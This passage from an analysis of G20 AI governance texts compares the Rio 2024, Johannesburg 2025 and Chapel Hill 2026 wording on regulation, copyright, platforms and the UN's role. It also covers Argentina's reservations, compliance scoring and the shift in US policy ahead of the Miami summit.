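The declaration also omits military uses of AI, although Lula had told the G7 in June that AI should be a tool for peace and not for war. The G20 is an economic forum, and the General Assembly had also left military AI out of its resolutions. These would be the usual reasons for the omission, but they don't fully explain it, because the leaders discuss Gaza, Ukraine and nuclear weapons in the same declaration.

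The declaration commits no money to AI and sets no deadline for any step in governing it. The White House's fact sheet lists $4 billion over three years for the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, subject to approval by Congress, and $630 million in financing for a Brazilian fibre-optic network, but it gives no figure for AI.

### Paragraph 28: copyright

The sentence on copyright is in a long paragraph about culture. The leaders call for "a strengthened and effective global engagement on the discussion of copyright" in the digital environment, and of AI's effects on "copyright right holders". They want governments to take a more serious part in this discussion, but do not say where it should take place, or whether developers should need permission or have to pay to train AI on protected works. The wording leans slightly towards rights holders, since it mentions them but not researchers,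 developers or readers.

In *G20 Final Declaration*, the Brazilian copyright scholars Rocha de Souza and Schirru compare the leaders' declaration with the one the G20's culture ministers had adopted in Salvador da Bahia. They call the ministers' text "intense" on copyright and AI and find the leaders "less assertive". This seems right, but the leaders had one sentence for the subject, and a more specific one would probably have forced them to take sides on training data, which a forum that works by consensus could hardly have done. A general call at least makes copyright a matter for heads of government.

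Rocha de Souza and Schirru also point to a more favourable passage later in the paragraph, where the leaders link intellectual property to labour standards and call for cooperation towards "fair pay and decent working conditions" for people in culture and the arts. This could matter more to a musician or translator than the copyright sentence, because people who do creative work often do not own the rights to it. But the leaders do not connect the passage to AI.

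### Paragraph 29: platforms, disinformation and Argentina

Most of the second half of paragraph 29 comes from sentences in the Maceió declaration. The leaders repeat what the ministers said about AI's effect on disinformation and hate speech, and about the transparency and responsibility of platforms. In one place they are firmer, changing the ministers' "seek to work with" platforms to "will work with".

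The cuts are larger and include the term "information integrity", around which the ministers had built their whole section. The leaders also left out the ministers' remark that economic incentives make the problem worse, their support for labelling AI-generated content, and their call for AI systems that handle content to be auditable. The leaders kept a statement that transparency and explainability about data, algorithms and content moderation "can be key". Paragraph 29 therefore treats AI mainly as something that speeds up a problem, and makes platforms more responsible than AI developers for dealing with that problem.

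Argentina objected even to this. *Plunging Prospects for the Rio Summit's Performance the Day Before* (Kirton, 2024) relays reports that President Javier Milei, who had just met Donald Trump in Florida, told his negotiator on arrival to change Argentina's long-established positions. Brazil did not give way on its main themes, according to DW (2024), and Milei let the declaration pass while stating his disagreements. His office said Argentina was "partially dissociating itself" from everything linked to the 2030 Agenda, the UN plan that contains the Sustainable Development Goals (Buenos Aires Times, *Milei voices dissent as Argentina rejects parts of G20 draft final declaration*, 2024).

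Argentina's reservations extend to paragraph 29. El Cronista's *El Gobierno salió a explicar sus posturas en el G20* (2024) describes a separate national declaration in which Argentina treated online speech as a red line and proposed deleting terms such as "disinformation", "hate speech" and "other online harms". The leaders kept those terms in paragraph 29. The leaders' declaration has no footnote or other mark of Argentina's dissent, so someone who read only that text would think that all members agreed. The declaration is not legally binding, so in practice the reservations only make it harder for other governments to hold Argentina to the paragraph as agreed language.

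It is less clear whether the reservations extend to paragraphs 77 to 79. Argentina was uneasy about AI rules. Buenos Aires Times' *Argentina refuses to sign G20 statement on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that earlier in November Argentina was the only G20 country whose head of parliament did not sign a joint declaration on the subject. But the accounts of its position at the summit do not include AI among its objections. One objection, quoted in El Marplatense's *Javier Milei apoyó el documento final del G20*, is to global governance institutions that impose on national sovereignty. Argentina could apply this objection to the UN clause, though that clause gives the UN no power to impose anything.

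One reply to Argentina's objection on free speech is that the leaders ask platforms for transparency and responsibility under existing laws, and do not ask anyone to remove or restrict content. A country with strong protections for speech can keep them. However, the leaders do not define disinformation or hate speech, so a government that wanted to silence critics could cite the paragraph as justification. The ministers at Maceió had partly addressed this concern by referring to freedom of expression in their annex on online information. When the leaders shortened the ministers' text, they cut this reference, which might have been the best answer to Milei. In paragraph 29 they mention fundamental freedoms only in connection with digital government services.

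## What governments did with the Rio text in 2025 and 2026

Only two AI items in the Rio declaration were concrete enough to check a year later: the "High-Level Initiative/Task-Force" in paragraph 79 and the labour ministers' guidelines for AI at work. South Africa set up the task force after taking over the G20 presidency in December 2024, but the guidelines are harder to trace.

### The task force and the workplace guidelines

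South Africa chose the stronger of the two options and created a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation for Sustainable Development. The Digital Economy Working Group also kept AI as one of its four priorities, according to the G20 statement on its September 2025 meeting, so two G20 bodies dealt with AI that year.

The South African government wanted the work to end in a ministerial declaration. At the task force's third meeting, Gungubele, South Africa's deputy communications minister, urged participants to ensure that the voice of the Global South was "embedded in every line" of it. But the ministerial meeting in Cape Town on 30 September produced only a chair's statement, the G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025). Such a statement is the host's account of a meeting, so other members can disown any sentence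 in it. Most sentences in the Cape Town text begin with "the meeting", but a few first-person promises remain, probably from a draft declaration.

Research ICT Africa's *RIA responds to G20 issue statements* (2025) blames unnamed "key G20 Member States" for refusing to support the South African agenda. The think tank had advised the presidency all year and was disappointed, so it is hardly neutral, but the form of the outcome supports its main point. The agenda had covered the whole chain of AI production, including labour exploitation in mines, data labelling, and the energy and water that data centres use. None of these three appears in the body of the task force's statement.

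The meeting's text is closer to the digital ministers' Maceió declaration than to the Rio declaration. It repeats the ministers' formula of "risk-based and human-centric, development-oriented, innovation-friendly" approaches, welcomes both General Assembly resolutions and recalls the Global Digital Compact, all of which the leaders had left out in Rio. It also affirms that jurisdictions are entitled to "develop, adopt and regulate AI". The task force's two practical products are the AI for Africa Initiative, a voluntary platform for cooperation between the G20 and the African Union, and UNESCO's Technology Policy Assistance Facility, which helps countries write AI policies.

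There is no clear sign that the labour ministers wrote their guidelines. They met again in July 2025 and adopted the G20's Fancourt Declaration (2025). A set of G20 principles on employment from that year calls for "sufficient policy and regulatory attention" to AI in the workplace, in line with national circumstances. This is a request for each government to make rules or policies, not a set of common guidelines. The leaders did not return to the guidelines in the AI section they adopted in November 2025.

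### The Johannesburg declaration

The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit of 22 and 23 November 2025. Those present adopted a declaration on the first day "despite US attempts to stop it", according to The Free Press Journal's *G20 Summit 2025* (2025). Argentina also opposed the text, according to allAfrica's *What Africa Stands to Gain from the Historic G20 Leaders' Declaration* (2025). The Rio declaration therefore remains the last leaders' text on AI that the United States accepted, and a diplomat who cites the Johannesburg declaration as agreed language is likely to be challenged.

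Paragraphs 44 to 47 of the G20's Johannesburg declaration cover AI. The leaders repeated Rio's list of twelve matters that "must be addressed" without changing any of them. They also kept the sentence on the United Nations but added the word "relevant", so the UN now has a role "alongside other relevant existing fora". A government can use that word to question whether another forum counts, but it does not change the UN's own position.

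The leaders cut more from the Rio text than they added. They dropped the "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach", which Rio had kept from the New Delhi declaration, and did not replace it. They still promised "further discussions" but no longer specified that these would be about international governance for AI. They reaffirmed the G20 AI Principles but left out the UNESCO Recommendation. They also did not mention the UN's scientific panel and dialogue on AI, which the General Assembly had created three months earlier.

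The text on AI was no bolder even though the United States, the most sceptical government, had stayed at home. Elsewhere in the declaration the leaders reaffirmed multilateralism "with the UN at its core", but they did not apply this to AI. The negotiators may have wanted to stay close to wording that Washington had once accepted, or other members may have had their own reservations and been content to let the United States take the blame. The published text fits either explanation.

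The Johannesburg declaration is more specific than Rio's on capacity building, at least for Africa. The leaders welcomed the AI for Africa Initiative and listed what African countries need: computing power, talent and training, representative datasets, and infrastructure. They supported "Africa-centric sovereign AI capabilities", a phrase close to the "autonomy" that ministers had removed from Brazil's annex at Maceió. The task force's statement had read "We will promote access to computing power", but the leaders wrote that they "encourage the promotion of access", and they left funding to "voluntary contributions".

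The G20 members did not name a sum. The largest pledge at the summit came from a guest, the United Arab Emirates, which announced $1 billion for AI projects in African countries.

### Counting and scoring the commitments

The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto tracks what members do after each summit. *The Rio Summit's Solid Decision-Making Performance* (Kirton and Warren 2024) counts 174 commitments in the Rio declaration, five of them (3 percent) in the AI section. The group defines a commitment as a specific, collectively agreed statement of intent to take future action.

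*The 2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Commitments* (Warren, 2024) lists the five. Four are sentences from paragraph 77, including those on the pro-innovation approach and international governance, and the fifth is the promise of responsible AI in paragraph 78. The count is generous, since it includes a sentence in which the leaders "recognize the need" to use AI's opportunities without planning to do anything. The list omits the task force and capacity building, the parts of the section with the most visible results, presumably because the leaders only "look forward to" the first and "call for" the second.

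The group has not given any of the five a compliance score. Its *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) covers 13 selected commitments out of 174. For each one, it gives every member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failure or for acting against the commitment. It converts the average score S into a percentage using P = 50 × (S + 1). The members' average was +0.40, or 70 percent. Brazil and the European Union came first with 92 percent, and the United States came last with 27 percent.

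The closest thing to an AI score is the one for paragraph 29, where the leaders promised to work with online platforms on transparency and responsibility. Members averaged 79 percent. Full marks required strong action in meetings with both platforms and other stakeholders, while attending such meetings was enough for half marks, even without evidence of what the government said there. Wu and Kaur gave China and India full marks, the United States and Argentina half, and Mexico none. Argentina's record includes a data protection agreement with Ecuador, which has little to do with platforms. The score measures official activity, so a government could do well without any platform disclosing more than before.

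### The United Nations and BRICS

On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance without a vote, as it had promised in the Global Digital Compact. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report that should inform policy without prescribing it. The dialogue is a meeting of governments and others, and the Assembly scheduled its first two sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body deals with military AI.

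The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegation argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. By the end of that summer, "a United Nations panel", presumably this one, had warned that AI was developing faster than scientific understanding and government policy, according to *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News.

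These bodies can assess and discuss, but they cannot make rules. Their powers roughly match the role the Rio leaders gave the UN in "promoting international AI cooperation". A government that voted against the panel's members could hardly argue that the panel exceeded what the G20 had accepted in 2024.

Brazil's preference became clearer in July 2025, when it hosted the leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies, also in Rio. These leaders issued a separate statement on AI governance that placed the UN at the centre of the global effort and left out the G20 declaration's qualifier, "alongside other existing fora". Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa belong to both groups. They had accepted the weaker G20 clause eight months earlier, probably to secure the agreement of the United States and perhaps other rich members.

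South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, told the Cape Town meeting that the G20 task force had "echoed" the BRICS statement. The task force did share the statement's concern for developing countries, but the G20 leaders did not adopt the BRICS position on the UN's role, even in Johannesburg.

### The change in American policy

In 2024 the United States introduced the General Assembly's first resolution on AI and accepted the Rio text. President Trump's administration took a different position within weeks of taking office. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned against paralysing the technology with regulation, and the United States declined to sign the joint statement, as Stan (2026) recalls in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*.

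Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to exert central control over AI. He repeated the rejection of global governance at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The US position was therefore already clear when the American G20 presidency invited ministers to Chapel Hill, North Carolina, for 1 and 2 September 2026. A White House official said that the United States would press members not to set up new organisations to oversee AI development.

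### Chapel Hill and the Carolina Principles

The ministers adopted two main texts on 2 September. The first, the G20 (2026) innovation ministerial statement, covers policy frameworks, AI in public services, skills, intellectual property, standards and supply chains. The second, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*, contains 24 aims in three groups that follow a technology from research to market to wide use. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the result "a historic moment of unity" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). The ministers, however, describe themselves only as those "who assembled in Chapel Hill" and do not list who attended.

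| Subject | Rio, 2024 | Johannesburg, 2025 | Chapel Hill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI they want | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" | "Secure and trustworthy" |
| Approach to rules | "Pro-innovation", to "limit risks" | None stated | Existing rules first, new ones for gaps |
| International governance | "Further discussions" on it | "Further discussions", subject unstated | "National sovereignty", with room for "international discussions" |
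| United Nations | "Alongside other existing fora" | "Alongside other relevant existing fora" | No mention |
| Help for developing countries | Capacity building, unnamed initiatives | Voluntary contributions, mainly for Africa | Voluntary cooperation, capacity building |
| G20 AI Principles | "Reaffirm" | "Reaffirm" | "Acknowledge" |

In both texts the ministers call on members to write their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" over new technologies. The leaders in Rio had promised to promote international discussions together, but the ministers at Chapel Hill only allow members to take part in them. The South African chair had already affirmed each jurisdiction's right to regulate AI while also calling for global governance, whereas the United States used sovereignty as an alternative to global governance.

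The ministers leave each country free to write its own AI rules, but they also warn about rules that would inconvenience foreign suppliers. In the passage on supply chains, they seek to address "unnecessary data localization mandates" and compulsory technology transfer, which a government might use to build its own AI industry.

The American government did not get everything it had asked for. The ministers do not promise to avoid creating new oversight bodies, at home or abroad. They do not mention the UN, but a member can still take part in the UN dialogue and describe this as engagement in international discussions.

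The Carolina Principles are more precise on domestic rules than anything the leaders wrote in Rio. They state that governments should apply each sector's existing rules "where appropriate" and focus new regulation on "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address". Governments should also weigh what would be lost by delaying a technology or going without it. The statement brings back the term "risk-based", which the leaders had dropped in Rio, but only for deployment and "where appropriate".

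The principle's effect depends largely on what counts as a gap. A medicines regulator probably understands an AI diagnostic tool better than a new AI agency would. But no existing regulator is an obvious fit for a general-purpose model that people use for medicine, law and programming. A government could call this a novel consideration and legislate, and the principle would then permit much of the regulation its sponsors dislike.

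The loss of "safe" matters less than it may seem to, because no G20 text had defined the term. In ordinary usage, "secure" covers protection against attackers, and "safe" also covers unintended harm. The ministers still mention protecting people from risks, and they acknowledge the G20 AI Principles, one of which concerns safety. The loss of the twelve-item list around the word is more serious. Human rights, human oversight and biases are missing from the two Chapel Hill texts, which refer to "fundamental freedoms" instead. In their passage on standards, the ministers affirm that consumers will decide which AI models suit them "through free market competition". Consumers can judge whether a model is useful, but they are badly placed to detect a rare failure or a harm to third parties.

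The ministers still include capacity building, in a list that begins with "voluntary international cooperation" and ends with "voluntary technology partnerships". They mention help specifically for developing countries only on intellectual property, where it means learning to write and administer intellectual property laws. In a companion text on skills, *The G20 AI Prosperity Objectives* (G20, 2026), they favour employer-paid training and access to powerful computers for students. They want "clear communication" in workplaces that introduce AI, which requires less of employers than the consultation the leaders encouraged in Rio.

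The ministers say more about copyright than the leaders did. They note that "prior and express consent" and exceptions to copyright have both played a part in some members' laws, and they recognise the importance of "fair and appropriate remuneration". They mention both sides' arguments in the dispute over training data but leave each member to settle it through its own legal process.

Kratsios argued for the principles at the meeting, saying that policymakers should not treat every emerging technology "as a first-of-its-kind policy problem". According to the principles, each sector's existing rules come with expertise and enforcement tools, and new rules should not duplicate current protections. These are respectable arguments for starting with existing law, but they are weaker as arguments against international bodies, since a national regulator cannot easily examine a risk that starts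 in another country. As Geo News points out, the American position also largely matches what the biggest AI companies want, and nearly all of them are American. Competition with China gives Washington another reason to want other countries to keep using American technology.

Canada said before the meeting that it would ask for a balance between innovation and "public trust and safety". The ministers kept "trustworthy" but left out "safe", so they adopted at most half of Canada's phrase. The European reply consisted mainly of laws already in force. Stan notes that the European Union had its AI Act and was enforcing its Digital Services Act against ChatGPT. Elon Musk told the meeting that European policy "inhibits progress". If European ministers joined the consensus, as the Commerce Department's account implies, they gave up little, because they can describe the AI Act as a risk-based law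 for matters that older laws did not cover.

### The Miami summit

The leaders have not yet met under the American presidency. Their summit is due in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, and as of 5 December no draft wording on AI appears to be public.

The negotiations have mostly been about topics other than AI. In late June two delegates told the South China Morning Post that the United States wanted to narrow the agenda to immigration, crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade" (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*). On 4 December a Russian ambassador said that members still disagreed about several sections of the declaration (RIA Novosti, 2026, *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД*). Bazanov and Kostina (2026, *Заключить контакт*) trace the dispute to American demands to rewrite the rules of world trade.

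AI will nonetheless feature at the Miami summit. *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a book of leaders' articles that Global Governance Media published for the summit, lists three themes on its cover, one of which is innovation, including support for "super intelligence". Xi Jinping's article is titled "We need just, equitable artificial intelligence governance". Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, puts AI first in the title of his article on the agenda for 2027, when the United Kingdom hosts the G20.
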